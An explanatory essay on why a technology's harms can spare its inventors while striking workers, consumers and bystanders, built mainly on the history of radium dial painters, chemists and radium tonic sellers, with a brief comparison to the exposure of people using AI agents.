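# Harms that struck workers and consumers but missed a technology's inventors, from radium to AI agents

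## Hazard, exposure and the people exposed

Radium is a radioactive metal that American companies extracted from ore in the 1910s and 1920s and sold for cancer treatment and for paint that glows in the dark. Workers at the U.S. Radium Corporation in Orange, New Jersey, handled it in very different ways. *Radium girls* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996) reports that the laboratory chemists typically worked with lead screens, masks and tongs. Elsewhere in the factory, young women painted watch dials with radium paint and swallowed some of it when they drew their brushes between their lips to get a fine point. Within a few years some of the painters were losing their teeth and parts of their jaws, and several died. Not every chemist took the precautions. Edwin Leman, a chemist at the company, scoffed at a warning about his bare-handed methods and died in 1925.

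Scientists of the time knew that radium could injure people. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, describes the court testimony of Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who in 1919 joined the U.S. Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory that measured radium for the industry. Her section chief taught her the dangers from the time she arrived, and she knew of his own radium burns. These dangers came from radium outside the body. Coursey writes that scientists were slow to recognise the harm from swallowing it, partly because some leading physicians were trying radium as an internal medicine. Kovarik and Neuzil judge the company more harshly. They write that its owners knew the paint was harmful, citing a company publication that listed dozens of references on the dangers of radium, some from as early as 1906. The two accounts conflict less than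 they seem to, because the owners could have known that radium was dangerous without knowing which kind of exposure was worst.

That gap matters for other technologies too. Producers, the experts who invent, design or develop a technology, are often its first users and sometimes its first casualties. Their own experience can still fail to reveal the worst harm, even though we might expect them to notice whatever is wrong with the technology. To explain when this happens, we have to distinguish the hazard from the ways people are exposed to it.

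### Hazard, exposure and dose

A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, and gives the example that a shark in the sea is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk. The dictionary entry *hazard* from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, similarly defines the word as a set of inherent properties that make a substance or process capable of harm, depending on the degree of exposure. Radium had the same inherent properties in the laboratory and in the painting room, so the hazard alone cannot explain why the painters' jaws decayed.

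The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2020) gives the fullest definitions for exposure. The agency wrote the guidelines for chemicals outside the workplace and excluded radiation, but the vocabulary suits radium well enough. Exposure is contact between a thing and the outer surface of a person for some length of time, so a swimmer in the shark's bay is exposed and a sunbather on the beach is not.

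The EPA describes an exposure by how much, how often and how long. Duration matters because midday sun that leaves most people's skin unharmed after ten minutes can burn it after three hours. The agency also distinguishes the period over which contact recurs from the time spent in contact. A woman who painted dials for three years had an exposure duration of three years, although the brush was between her lips only for moments at a time.

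The route is the way a hazard reaches a person. A mouthful of water is harmless to swallow but dangerous to inhale. EPA defines dose as the amount that gets past the body's outer surface, which can be far less than the amount in the room. Michigan State University's public guidance illustrates dose with water, which people need to live but which can hurt them if they drink too much too quickly.

The amount of radium a person handled could be a poor guide to the dose they received. The Bureau of Standards staff worked with gram quantities. When physicians exhumed the dial painter Amelia Maggia in 1927, five years after her death, they found 48.4 micrograms of radium in her body, about one twenty-thousandth of a gram. Measured by the weight of radium within reach, the Bureau's physicists had far greater exposure. But Maggia's radium was in her bones, because the body takes up radium much as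 it takes up calcium. EPA notes that a dose lasts at least as long as the exposure that caused it, and here it lasted far longer. Another painter, Grace Fryer, left the factory in 1920 for a job in a bank, and her teeth began to fall out about two years later.

Susceptibility is how readily a given exposure harms a given person. A peanut that is harmless to one child can kill another who is allergic. EPA uses the term only for biological causes, such as age, genes or an existing disease, and treats differences in exposure separately. For example, infants under five months eat about 19 grams of apple per kilogram of body weight a day, and adults about 2 grams, so infants take in nearly ten times as much of any pesticide residue on apples for their weight. That is a difference in exposure. Infants would also be more susceptible if each microgram did them more damage. Susceptibility can change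 quickly, and EPA uses the term "windows of susceptibility" for periods in a person's development when a substance has its greatest effect.

Protection is anything that reduces exposure or the resulting harm. *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from the European food information organisation EUFIC, gives the example of cooking an egg thoroughly to kill *Salmonella* bacteria. Protection often works against only one route of exposure. A lead screen weakens the rays that reach a chemist's body from a tube of radium, but it does nothing for a person who swallows radium paint. Protection also limits what its users can learn about a hazard, since people who work behind lead see only how radium affects people who are shielded from it.

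### Producers, production workers, consumers and bystanders

Pesticide regulators sort people by how they are exposed. *Guidance on the assessment of exposure of operators, workers, residents and bystanders* (Charistou, Coja and colleagues, 2022) divides them into four groups for the European Union. Operators mix, load and spray the pesticide and clean the machinery. Workers enter a treated field or handle a treated crop as part of their jobs. Bystanders happen to be beside the field during or soon after spraying. Residents live, work or go to school next to it, and may be there for up to 24 hours a day. The British regulator, HSE, uses a similar division. Under its *Bystander & resident exposure* guidance, assessors assume that bystanders take no action to avoid or control their exposure, which is sensible because bystanders may not know that anyone is spraying.

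None of these categories is for the chemists who developed the pesticide. A regulator wants to know how much pesticide reaches the people around the field, and can leave out the laboratory. Comparing the producers' experience with everyone else's requires slightly different categories that include the producers.

Production workers are employees who make or apply a product but lack the producers' knowledge of it or control over it. The dial painters are the standard example. Consumers buy or use the finished product. They include patients, even though a doctor usually chooses the treatment. Bystanders neither make the product nor chose to use it, but it affects them. The Harvard physiologist Cecil Drinker, who inspected the Orange factory, found that the painters' hair, dresses and underclothes glowed in a dark room. A relative who washed those clothes at home would have been a bystander.

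The groups differ in what their members know and what they can refuse. Producers generally understand the hazard and design their own working conditions. Employers set the conditions for production workers. Fryer, for example, said her instructors told her to point the brush with her lips. Consumers can decline to buy, but they base that decision on what the seller discloses. Bystanders often have no say in their exposure.

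One person can hold two of these roles. Charistou and colleagues note that, in their own categories, a bystander can also be a resident. In the radium industry, the dial painters were production workers, and some were also consumers in a sense. Outside work they painted their hair, nails and teeth as a party trick, according to the Harvard School of Public Health, at a time when spas and tonic makers were selling radium as a health treatment.

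Producers can also be exposed to the hazard. Herman Schlundt, a chemistry professor who advised the U.S. Radium Corporation, swallowed radium to see how quickly it would clear from his urine. The painters swallowed radium too, but his exposure probably had little else in common with theirs, since he was running a test on himself and they were pointing brushes with their mouths all day. Coursey thinks having such an adviser probably left the New Jersey painters worse off than other people exposed to radium. If so, Schlundt's brief exposure made matters worse because it reassured him.

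### Four ways in which exposure can differ

A person's exposure pattern is the route, amount and duration of their contact with a hazard, together with the setting and any protection they have. Production workers, consumers or bystanders can differ from the producers in the route of exposure, the amount, or the manner or setting of use. They may also be more susceptible than the producers to the same exposure.

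Each of these differences stands out in a historical case. For the dial painters, it was the route of exposure. Some promoters of radium tonics took them as their customers did, so the amount matters most in that case. Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, damaged children whose mothers took it during early pregnancy, a stage of susceptibility that any adult chemist had already passed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave some patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and how and where hospitals used it contributed greatly.

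The cases are less clear-cut than they look in that list. Some dial painters were as young as 15, and growing bones take up radium, so susceptibility may have added to the effect of the route of exposure. Amount includes a product's strength and how often and for how many years a person uses it. An average can hide the most heavily exposed people, so Charistou and colleagues base their one-day estimates on the 95th percentile of measured exposures, which only one measurement in twenty exceeds, and start from the 75th percentile for longer periods. A regulator would learn very little about either figure from a few dozen producers who use their own product moderately.

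Expert knowledge of a hazard does not by itself show how people will be exposed to it. EPA notes that scientists can predict how a substance behaves from its physical and chemical properties, but have no comparable basis for predicting human activity. Exposure scientists treat what people do as a random variable and estimate its distribution from observations or models. Even a chemist who knows everything about radium has to visit the workroom, or send someone, to learn that an instructor tells teenagers to shape their brushes to a point with their lips. Software engineers have a related tool, the operational profile, which lists the conditions in which people use a product and how often each occurs.

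### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out actions. With access to a web browser and a payment card, for example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot could only suggest. Given an instruction, an agent typically chooses an action, such as opening a page or running a command, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. "Exposure" to an agent means the conditions under which a person depends on it or is affected by it. These include the task, the accounts and files the agent can reach, whether a person approves each step, and whether that person could recognise a mistake in time to undo it. Exposure therefore differs between a programmer who lets an agent edit a spare copy of her own code and a shopkeeper who lets the same agent pay his suppliers but cannot read its record of what it did.

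The same four groups apply to AI agents. The producers are the staff of the companies that develop agents, and they too hold several roles, since an engineer who builds an agent may also use it at home to plan a holiday. An office clerk whose employer requires her to work through an agent is in roughly the same position as the dial painter, although the agent is not necessarily harming her. A job applicant rejected by an employer's agent is a bystander, and may never learn that an agent was involved.

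The comparison between radium and AI agents is otherwise loose, because software has no physical dose that builds up in the user as radium builds up in bone. A person can use an agent a thousand times without harm and lose a year of records the next time. More use means more chances of a failure, but the damage from each failure depends on what the agent could access at the time.

The hazard is also harder to separate from the exposure with AI agents than with radium. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years and the same properties in every building. An agent's capacity to cause harm depends partly on the tools and permissions its user grants, so two people with the same product can face different hazards. The producer can also change the software after release. An update can remove a fault for every user at once, whereas no company could remove the radium already in a painter's skeleton.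 Updates can also introduce faults that were absent when the staff last tested the agent.

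## How radium harmed chemists and dial painters differently

Radiation reached the chemists at the Orange factory mainly from outside the body and the dial painters mainly from inside it, and the two groups tended to develop different diseases.

### Radium outside and inside the body

Radium and the elements it decays into give off three kinds of radiation. Alpha particles are comparatively heavy and lose their energy over a very short distance, so a sheet of paper stops them. Beta particles are electrons and travel further. Gamma rays resemble X-rays and can cross the whole body. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a photographic test of these differences, taken from an early dial painter's file. Beta and gamma rays from her remains could reach the photographic plate through paper, but only gamma rays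 could reach it through a sheet of lead.

Radium in a closed tube therefore harms people mainly through gamma rays, and the exposure ends when the chemist walks away. A lead screen absorbs some of the rays. Tongs also help, because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. Holding a tube 30 centimetres from the fingers instead of 2 cuts the radiation reaching them by a factor of 225.

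None of this helps once the radium is inside the body. Alpha particles, which the dead outer layer of the skin stops when the source is outside, then strike living cells directly. They travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue and release all their energy along the way. No screen can be placed between the radium and the cells, and the exposure continues after the person leaves work.

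The radium stays in the body because the body treats it much like calcium. According to *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021), the body excretes about a third of the radium that enters the blood, mostly through the colon. Soft tissues take up much of the rest but lose most of it within days. In bone, radium first collects on the surfaces, and some of this returns to the blood within hours or days. Some moves deeper, and a small part becomes fixed in the bone crystals until the body breaks down and rebuilds that piece of bone. An adult's skeleton typically holds 20 to 40 percent of an injected dose after one day and 2 to 4 percent after a year.

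The loss then becomes very slow. Robert Rowland, the first director of the radium research centre at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, gives a formula for it in his history *Radium in Humans* (1994). Argonne scientists derived the formula in 1955 from hospital patients who had received known injections:

R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

R is the fraction of the radium still in the body, and t is the number of days since it entered the blood. Suppose a woman swallows 1,000 microcuries (µCi) of radium. A microcurie is a unit of radioactivity, equal to about one microgram of radium-226, the most common form. An adult's gut absorbs roughly a fifth of swallowed radium, so her systemic intake, the amount that enters her blood, is about 200 µCi. By the formula, about 5 µCi remain after one year, 1.5 µCi after ten years and 0.9 µCi after thirty. Each microcurie of radium-226 releases 37,000 alpha particles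 a second, and its decay products release more. Later measurements showed that people with small intakes lost radium faster than the formula predicts. Bone damage could slow the loss in people with extremely high intakes.

Rowland and his colleagues examined thin slices of bone from heavily exposed people and found mineral plugs in the tiny canals that carry blood vessels through bone. The plugs could block up to a quarter of the canals, and the researchers thought the loss of blood supply was a main reason the bone died. Bacteria that entered through the teeth could then infect a painter's jaw, and the infection would not heal. Other bones broke without a fall. Radium-226 also decays into radon, a gas that can collect in the air spaces of the skull, where it caused cancers of the sinuses and of the mastoid, the bone behind the ear.

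### Painting dials at U.S. Radium and Radium Dial

Luminous paint contained radium, an adhesive and a zinc sulfide powder that glows when alpha particles strike it. Sabin von Sochocky, who had trained in medicine and physics in Europe, developed a version that was cheaper than the European paints and began selling watches with it in 1913. Two years later he and George Willis founded the company that became the U.S. Radium Corporation. The company prospered from wartime demand and moved to Orange in 1917. From 1919 its paint also contained radium-228, a cheaper form of radium that the industry called mesothorium. Radium-228 has a half-life of less than six years, but it settles in bone as radium-226 does, and its decay products include alpha emitters.

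The other large employer, the Radium Dial Company, was a division of a Pennsylvania radium producer. By 1922 it had settled in a former high school in Ottawa, Illinois. In 1925 a company officer told Swen Kjaer, an investigator for the U.S. Department of Labor, that Radium Dial had employed about 1,000 young women since 1917. Its painters were finishing about 4,300 dials a day.

Kjaer also interviewed New Jersey painters in 1928, and Martinez and colleagues quote one woman's description. She received the luminous powder in tubes of one or two grams and mixed a little at a time with adhesive in a crucible, usually getting some on her hands. In a day she painted 100 to 125 large dials, or 400 to 500 small watch dials. For paper dials she used gum arabic, a water-based adhesive, and pointed the brush in her mouth. At first she had a glass of water to rinse the brush, but the company took it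 away because rinsing wasted too much paint. For metal dials she used a varnish thinned with turpentine, and painters did not put those brushes in their mouths. According to other interviews that year, painters could eat while they worked.

The choice of adhesive affected how much radium a painter swallowed. Martinez and colleagues explain that water separates the hairs of a brush, so painters using a water-based adhesive had to point the brush more often. The mixture was also less unpleasant to put in the mouth than varnish-based paint, which was easier to apply with a glass rod or metal pen. This probably explains why early European dial painters did not fall ill as the Americans did.

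U.S. Radium gave its painters cloths for shaping their brushes in 1919, but withdrew them because they wasted paint. Radium Dial told Kjaer that it was practically impossible to stop its workers from pointing brushes with their mouths. In Kate Moore's *The Radium Girls* (2017), one New Jersey painter recalls that von Sochocky passed through the room in 1918 and told her not to put the brush in her mouth because she would get sick. Most painters kept pointing their brushes with their lips for several more years.

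Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University whom U.S. Radium engaged in 1925, tried to measure how much paint the women swallowed. At a factory where painters pointed their brushes by drawing them through a cloth, he collected all the cloths from one week's work and measured the paint on them. He estimated that a painter who used her lips could have swallowed 500 milligrams of paint a day, out of the 10 grams she used. The method assumes that lips remove as much paint from a brush as cloth does.

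Flinn did not work out how much radium this paint contained, and contemporary estimates of its strength differ widely. Using figures from Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner who investigated the illness, Rowland calculates that 500 milligrams contained 13 to 17 µCi. Kjaer's average gives only 2.5 µCi. Kjaer's figure agrees better with Radium Dial's statement that each painter handled about 1,000 µCi a month, since a painter using 10 grams a day of paint at that strength would handle slightly more than that. Some paint may have been stronger, but even 2.5 µCi is a large amount to swallow every working day.

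### Who absorbed the radium

Decades later, Argonne scientists and their predecessors measured the radium in former workers, using the radon in their breath and the gamma rays from their bodies, and calculated how much had originally entered the blood. The average for dial painters was more than 10 times that of dial handlers, who worked with the painted dials but did not apply the paint, and about 100 times that of the least exposed groups, such as office staff who worked away from the dials.

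In 1929, the U.S. Department of Labor published a national count of people whom radioactive materials had injured or killed. Its investigators visited 31 plants, including every important dial-painting plant, and found 42 cases. Thirty-three were dial painters, all of whom had pointed their brushes with their lips, and 25 of them came from the Orange plant. The other nine cases included eight deaths, five of them at Orange. The count missed most of the eventual harm because many of the cancers had not yet appeared.

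Most plants reported banning lip-pointing around 1925, although some painters remembered continuing for another year or two. Measured intakes fell sharply after 1926. Rowland found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the dial industry after 1925, even though thousands of women joined it during the Second World War. A study that followed dial workers to the end of 1989 found 85 deaths from radium-induced cancers among 1,301 women hired before 1930, and none among 1,242 women hired between 1930 and 1949. The later group had 350 deaths from all causes, compared with an expected 343.

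The women hired later still worked with radium. A government survey of several plants in the early 1930s found painters using 50 to 500 micrograms of it a day. They also received up to 0.46 gray a year of radiation from outside their bodies (the gray measures how much radiation energy tissue absorbs). Other conditions had changed too, since the industry had stopped using mesothorium and knew that its workers needed protection. Still, these cancers disappeared while women went on painting with radium, which is strong evidence that swallowing it had caused them.

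### The chemists and the inventor of the paint

Chemists at the Orange plant also died. Martland's 1931 table of 18 dead workers there includes four male chemists and gives anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, as the cause of death for all four. Gamma rays from radium on a laboratory bench can reach bone marrow, which makes blood cells, throughout the body without any radium entering it.

In 1969 researchers exhumed one of the four, a chemist who had died in 1922. They found only 0.006 µCi of radium-226 in his remains and calculated a systemic intake of 0.2 µCi, with a similar intake of radium-228. Four painters from the same plant who died of bone cancer had taken in roughly 240 to more than 400 µCi of radium-226, over a thousand times as much, along with large amounts of radium-228. Rowland concludes that external gamma rays might have caused the chemist's anaemia, and perhaps that of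 others. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one body and anaemia has many other causes. But the chemist's intake was so small that swallowed radium is very unlikely to have killed him.

Von Sochocky left U.S. Radium in 1922 and started a company that supplied radium to doctors. He later worked with Martland on methods for detecting radioactivity in living people, including the painters. In November 1928 he died of aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. His death shows that the paint's inventor was not safe from radium, but it is weaker evidence than the exhumed chemist's death for the effect of gamma rays alone, because he had handled radium for at least fifteen years and may have breathed or swallowed some.

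The harms to the two groups partly overlapped. At least one radium chemist, first exposed in 1912, developed bone cancer, and Rowland thinks a few chemists may have both inhaled and swallowed radium. Some of the painters had anaemia as well as decaying jaws. Martland attributed this to the radium and mesothorium they had swallowed, which is plausible because radium in bone irradiates the marrow inside it.

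In an unpublished memo, Kjaer suggested another cause. The Orange plant housed its laboratory and dial painters in the same building, which as far as he knew no other American dial factory did. The laboratory refined mesothorium and probably radium too, so gamma rays from the chemists' work may have reached the dial painters, adding to their own exposure. Investigators apparently never followed up the suggestion, and no surviving records would let anyone estimate the dose.

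Painters also received gamma rays from the paint and from the finished dials on their desks. Rowland and his colleagues studied 1,261 female painters and found 26 deaths from breast cancer where they expected 16. The deaths did not increase with the women's estimated whole-body dose from external radiation. A woman's breast dose would have depended on how close to her body she kept the paint, which nobody recorded. Another study found more breast cancer deaths than expected among dial workers in Orange and Ottawa, but only 15 percent of the expected number in Waterbury, Connecticut. The cause of the excess deaths is unknown.

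### How investigators traced the disease to the paint

The first known written suspicion of radium came in January 1923 from Martin Szamatolski, a consulting chemist for New Jersey's labour department. In 1924 Theodor Blum, a dentist, described in print an unusual bone infection in a dial painter's jaw, which he called "radium jaw". Early that year a dental firm told U.S. Radium that some of the company's employees appeared to have phosphorus poisoning, a more familiar condition. According to a 1928 letter from the company's president, managers thought the brushes might be responsible, so they had them sterilised and ordered painters to stop pointing them with their lips.

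U.S. Radium also hired Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who studied the plant with Katherine Drinker and William Castle. The team looked particularly for zinc poisoning because the paint contained so much zinc sulfide. In June 1924 Cecil Drinker told the company that he had found no direct cause for the illness but that radium looked suspicious. The company, which was facing lawsuits, asked the researchers to delay publication. They published in 1925 despite its objections and concluded that the radium in the paint was probably responsible.

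By then the New Jersey Consumers' League had prompted Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, to take up the case. In May 1925 he described 5 dead and 12 living people with stubborn jaw infections and severe anaemia. He connected their illness with lip-pointing, but blamed mesothorium because he believed the sick women had used paint containing nothing else. He was partly wrong, since radium-226 causes the same injuries, and painters in Illinois and Connecticut later developed them.

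In 1925 Martland and his colleagues detected gamma rays coming from living painters and radon in their breath. They also placed bone samples against dental X-ray film, and radiation from the bones marked it. These tests showed that the women had radium in their bodies, which an inspection of the workroom could not have shown.

Martland was less certain how the radium did its damage. He first thought it collected mainly in the spleen, liver, marrow and bones. In October 1925 he read his paper to a group of New York pathologists, and Flinn asked why swallowing a little radium destroyed the women's jaws when injections of it apparently did not destroy patients' jaws. Martland answered that radium deposited in the bone had nothing to do with the jaw damage. He thought specks of paint left on the gums and teeth were making the mouth's ordinary bacteria more active. Later work showed that the radium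 in the bone mattered a great deal.

Flinn had started his own investigation for U.S. Radium that March. In 1926 he published a paper concluding that dial painting posed no industrial hazard, although he noted that five painters from Orange had died of a cause he could not determine. He changed his mind after examining a painter from the Waterbury Clock Company in Connecticut. She had broken her thigh bone when she tripped, without falling, and measurements suggested that her body contained about 100 µCi of radium. She died in 1927. At first Flinn called radium a partial, if not the primary, cause of her illness, and in 1928 he accepted that radioactive material caused the painters' disease.

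The bone cancers became clear only after this dispute. In 1929 Martland and a colleague reported two cases among 15 women who had died of radium poisoning, which they considered too many to be a coincidence. By 1931 he had counted five among the 18 dead workers from Orange, and another in a painter who had worked in New York and Connecticut. Some of these women had been well for years after leaving the factory. Unlike a radiation burn on a chemist's hand, their illness came too late for anyone in the workroom to notice.

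### How the risk rose with intake

After the Second World War, researchers studied dial workers partly because plutonium, like radium, settles in bone. By 1990 the Argonne files listed 6,675 people exposed to radium, including dial workers, patients and chemists. Of these, 85 had developed bone sarcoma, a cancer that starts in bone. Scientists had measured the radium in 2,383 people, and 64 of them, or 2.7 percent, had the disease, compared with a natural lifetime risk of less than 0.1 percent.

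Risk depended heavily on the amount of radium. The researchers ranked the measured cases by systemic intake, counting each microcurie of radium-228 as 2.5 because it produced bone sarcomas more effectively. No bone sarcomas occurred among the 2,101 people with the lowest intakes. All 64 sarcomas occurred among the other 282 people, nearly a quarter of whom developed the disease. The smallest intake in a person with bone sarcoma was about 100 µCi, in a woman who began painting dials in 1918 and was diagnosed 63 years later. The earliest sarcoma in the files appeared five years after first exposure.

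Rowland and his colleagues looked for an equation that would describe this pattern. In 1978 and again in 1983 the best fit for bone sarcoma had the form

incidence = (C + βD²) × e^(−γD)

where D is systemic intake, C is the natural rate of the cancer, and β and γ are numbers estimated from the data. Because intake is squared, doubling a moderate intake roughly quadruples the added risk. The last term reduces the predicted rate at very high intakes. Rowland notes that people with enormous amounts of radium in their bodies would probably die of other radiation damage before a cancer had time to develop.

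The team then tested the 1983 equation on people who had not painted dials, such as patients and laboratory workers. It predicted 17.3 bone sarcomas among 138 women, and 15 occurred. It predicted 10.9 among 347 men, and 3 occurred. Men may be less susceptible, or the men in the files may not represent exposed men in general. The absence of radium-induced cancers among men in the dial industry is partly explained by how few of them painted dials, but those who did may also have had a lower risk than women from the same intake.

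Researchers disagreed about whether small intakes carry any risk. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for a practical threshold of 10 gray to the skeleton. He found no tumours among 503 suitable cases below that dose and 19 among 67 above it. He also thought that tumours take longer to appear at lower doses, so that below some level a person would die of something else first. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin argued that the data were compatible with a risk that rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Evans tested their model against the data and calculated that so large a mismatch had a probability of less than 1 in 200 million of arising by chance.

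A straight line with a gentler slope is harder to rule out. S. G. Goss proposed one that predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with low doses. None occurred, but if the line were correct, that would still happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, and Goss did not think this was enough to reject it. Rowland's final 1994 analysis used revised intakes and found that risk rose with roughly the third power of intake, so doubling the intake multiplied the added risk by about nine. A model with a threshold at 79 µCi also fitted the data. The records are not enough to show which model is correct, but both models predict very little risk at low intakes.

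Many people entered the files because they were already ill, which makes radium look more dangerous than it was for the average painter. Of 1,468 female painters whom researchers measured, 42 had bone sarcomas. When Rowland's team counted only women who had survived at least two years after their first measurement, 13 sarcomas remained among 1,257. This bias affects the share of exposed people who developed cancer, but it cannot explain the absence of sarcomas at low intakes.

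Most dial workers lived as long as other women. Among those hired before 1930, 724 died from causes other than radium-induced cancer, slightly fewer than the expected 755. However, an earlier study with the same result could not include some of the first painters, who had taken in very large amounts of radium and died soon after leaving the work. Rowland stresses that the great majority of people exposed to radium had no recognisable illness from it, which he thinks few people appreciate.

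Because the risk rose steeply with dose, producers would have learned little by trying a small amount of radium themselves. To get 100 µCi into the blood, an adult would have to swallow about 500 µCi. A painter who swallowed 500 milligrams of paint a day, Flinn's figure, would reach that total in about 200 working days if the paint was as strong as Kjaer estimated. A chemist who swallowed a few microcuries as a test would almost certainly have felt nothing, and would not have developed bone cancer within five years even after swallowing a hundred times more.

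### Recalculating the doses

Argonne's radium programme ended in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the people it had measured were still alive. Researchers have since revived it as part of the Million Person Study, which examines radiation risks among American workers and veterans. The American Nuclear Society's *The U.S. Million Person Study of Low-Dose-Rate Health Effects* lists the study's groups, including 135,000 nuclear power plant workers and about 3,300 radium dial painters, a group that also includes some handlers. Martinez and colleagues planned to trace deaths in the dial group to the end of 2019, which would cover nearly the whole lives of women who began painting as teenagers. They also planned to look for dementia and other brain diseases, which earlier studies had not examined.

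The 2025 work by Martinez and colleagues shows how much the older estimates of radium intake may change. They reassessed the intake of a woman who started at Radium Dial in 1923, aged 15, and worked there for four years. She developed bone cancer in her hand in 1967 and later a cancer of the middle ear and mastoid, and she died of brain cancer in 1976. Argonne had estimated her systemic intake at 274 µCi, which implies that she swallowed about 1,370 µCi. Martinez and colleagues estimate that she swallowed about 320 µCi, less than a quarter as much.

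Most of the difference comes from her age. Argonne had treated her as an adult, but a 15-year-old absorbs about 30 percent of the radium she swallows, compared with 20 percent for an adult, and sends more of it to her bones. So she would have needed to swallow less to have the same amount in her body decades later. Argonne had also relied on the last of eight measurements, from 1974, although a note in her file questioned its accuracy because facial paralysis might have interfered with the breath test. The new calculation uses all eight measurements and gives lifetime doses of 7.3 gray to the surfaces of her bones, 2.1 gray to her red marrow and 0.26 gray to her brain.

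At 30 percent absorption, swallowing 320 µCi would put slightly less than 100 µCi into the blood, below the lowest intake at which Argonne had recorded a bone sarcoma. One case cannot show how the other estimates will change, but more than a third of the workers in the new study were teenagers when they were hired. If recalculation lowers the estimates for other young painters by a similar proportion, the intake at which these cancers begin to appear will turn out to be lower than Argonne thought. In 2025 the team was still reviewing the records and had not yet applied its new methods to the whole group.

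## Radium tonics and the people who sold them

The dial painters swallowed radium, while most of the chemists kept it outside their bodies. Sellers of radium medicines, however, often took the same substance as their customers, and in the same way. Several sellers absorbed amounts that scientists now know to be dangerous. Two of them still lived past 80, while Eben Byers, the best-known customer, died at 51.

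### Radium as a medicine

American radium producers wanted more buyers for their expensive metal, and doctors were an obvious market. The Standard Chemical Company of Pennsylvania set up a biological laboratory and in 1913 founded a journal, *Radium*, in which doctors reported results with patients. Frederick Proescher, the laboratory's director, described injecting 34 people with radium. He gave 16 arthritis patients between 70 and 350 µCi each, wrote that people tolerated up to 1,000 µCi well, and estimated the lethal dose at 60,000 µCi.

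Rowland's history for Argonne National Laboratory, however, estimates that a woman injected with 1,000 µCi has a 30 to 50 percent chance of developing a bone sarcoma or a cancer of the sinuses or mastoid 5 to more than 50 years later. Proescher published in 1913 and 1914, too soon after his injections for such cancers to have appeared.

The company's staff also experimented on themselves. One, a 33-year-old named Seil, swallowed two 50 µCi doses a week apart so that he and his colleagues could measure how quickly radium left the body. About 20 µCi of the total would have entered his blood. Researchers who exhumed him decades later calculated that 73 µCi had entered his blood, so he had probably taken radium at other times too. He died at 69 of a bowel disease.

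### Bailey's business

William Bailey, who made the tonic Radithor, had no medical or scientific degree, although he claimed a doctorate from the University of Vienna. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a page from a collection of historical radiation instruments, describes his earlier businesses. A court sent him to prison for 30 days after he took about 1,500 orders for a new car when his factory was an abandoned sawmill containing a box of tools. In 1918 another court fined him for false claims about an impotence remedy.

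By 1922 he was selling radium in tablets called Arium. According to ORAU's *Arium Radium Tablets (ca. 1925)*, government chemists found 8.58 nanocuries of radium in each tablet in 1926. A customer following the instructions to take two with every meal would have swallowed about 51 nanocuries (0.05 µCi) a day.

Radithor, which Bailey began producing in East Orange, New Jersey, in 1925, was far stronger. Each half-ounce bottle contained distilled water with at least 1 µCi of radium-226 and 1 µCi of radium-228, so one bottle held as much radium-226 as about 117 Arium tablets. Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less, and nobody did. He also guaranteed that Radithor was "harmless in every respect".

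A bottle cost $1, and a case of 30 was a month's supply. The directions on a vial at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History are to drink the entire contents at one time after any meal. Bailey marketed the drink for some 160 conditions, according to Greg Daugherty at History.com. Bailey sold an estimated 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930, at a profit margin that ORAU puts at about 400 percent.

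Bailey said he sold Radithor on doctors' prescriptions, but Rowland writes that people could buy it over the counter or by mail. IFLScience's *The Man Who Drank Radioactive Juice Until His Bones Crumbled* adds that Bailey offered doctors money for each drink they prescribed. None of these arrangements limited how many bottles a customer could drink.

### Eben Byers

Byers was a wealthy Pittsburgh ironmaster who had won the U.S. amateur golf championship in 1906. In 1927 he hurt his arm falling out of a railway berth, and a local doctor, Charles Moyar, recommended Radithor. Byers drank about three bottles a day for two years, starting that December. He felt invigorated, sent cases to friends and gave some to his racehorses. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. A New York X-ray specialist who had seen several of the New Jersey dial painters recognised the symptoms of radium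 poisoning.

The Federal Trade Commission, a U.S. agency that acts against false advertising, was already pursuing Bailey. Its complaint dates from February 1930 (*In matter of Bailey Radium Laboratories, Inc., et al., complaint and order*, 1932). In September 1931 one of the commission's lawyers, Robert Winn, visited Byers at his house on Long Island. Surgeons had removed most of Byers's lower jaw and all of his upper jaw except two front teeth, and he could hardly speak.

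After Byers testified, Bailey did not contest the charges. On 19 December 1931 the commission ordered his company to stop making various claims about Radithor's medical value and describing it as harmless. The order dealt with advertising and did not remove Bailey from the business. In the early 1930s he ran three more companies that sold radioactive products. He later blamed the Depression for their failure.

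Byers died on 31 March 1932, more than three months after the order. The autopsy report listed the causes as a decayed jaw, a brain abscess, anaemia and pneumonia. Some popular accounts say he died of cancer, but the report listed no cancer.

The autopsy report also estimated that he had drunk about 1,400 bottles, but three a day for two years would be nearly 2,200. Researchers exhumed him in 1965 and found 6.1 µCi of radium in his body. They calculated that 349 µCi of radium-226 and 600 µCi of radium-228 had entered his blood. If he absorbed one-fifth of the radium he drank, he must have swallowed nearly 5,000 µCi, the amount in about 2,400 bottles at the guaranteed minimum strength. He could have drunk fewer if the bottles were stronger than Bailey promised.

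### How much the sellers took

Everett Field, a physician, briefly managed the New York office of Standard Chemical's sales company and then built a lucrative radium practice. In 1926 he wrote that he had given 6,000 injections in 12 years. ORAU reports that he and Bailey made an agreement in 1923 about combining radium with goats' glands. Findley John, a physician in the Midwest, gave hundreds of patients radium by mouth and by injection.

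The table shows systemic intakes from Rowland. He doesn't name the isotope for John, who gave his patients radium-226.

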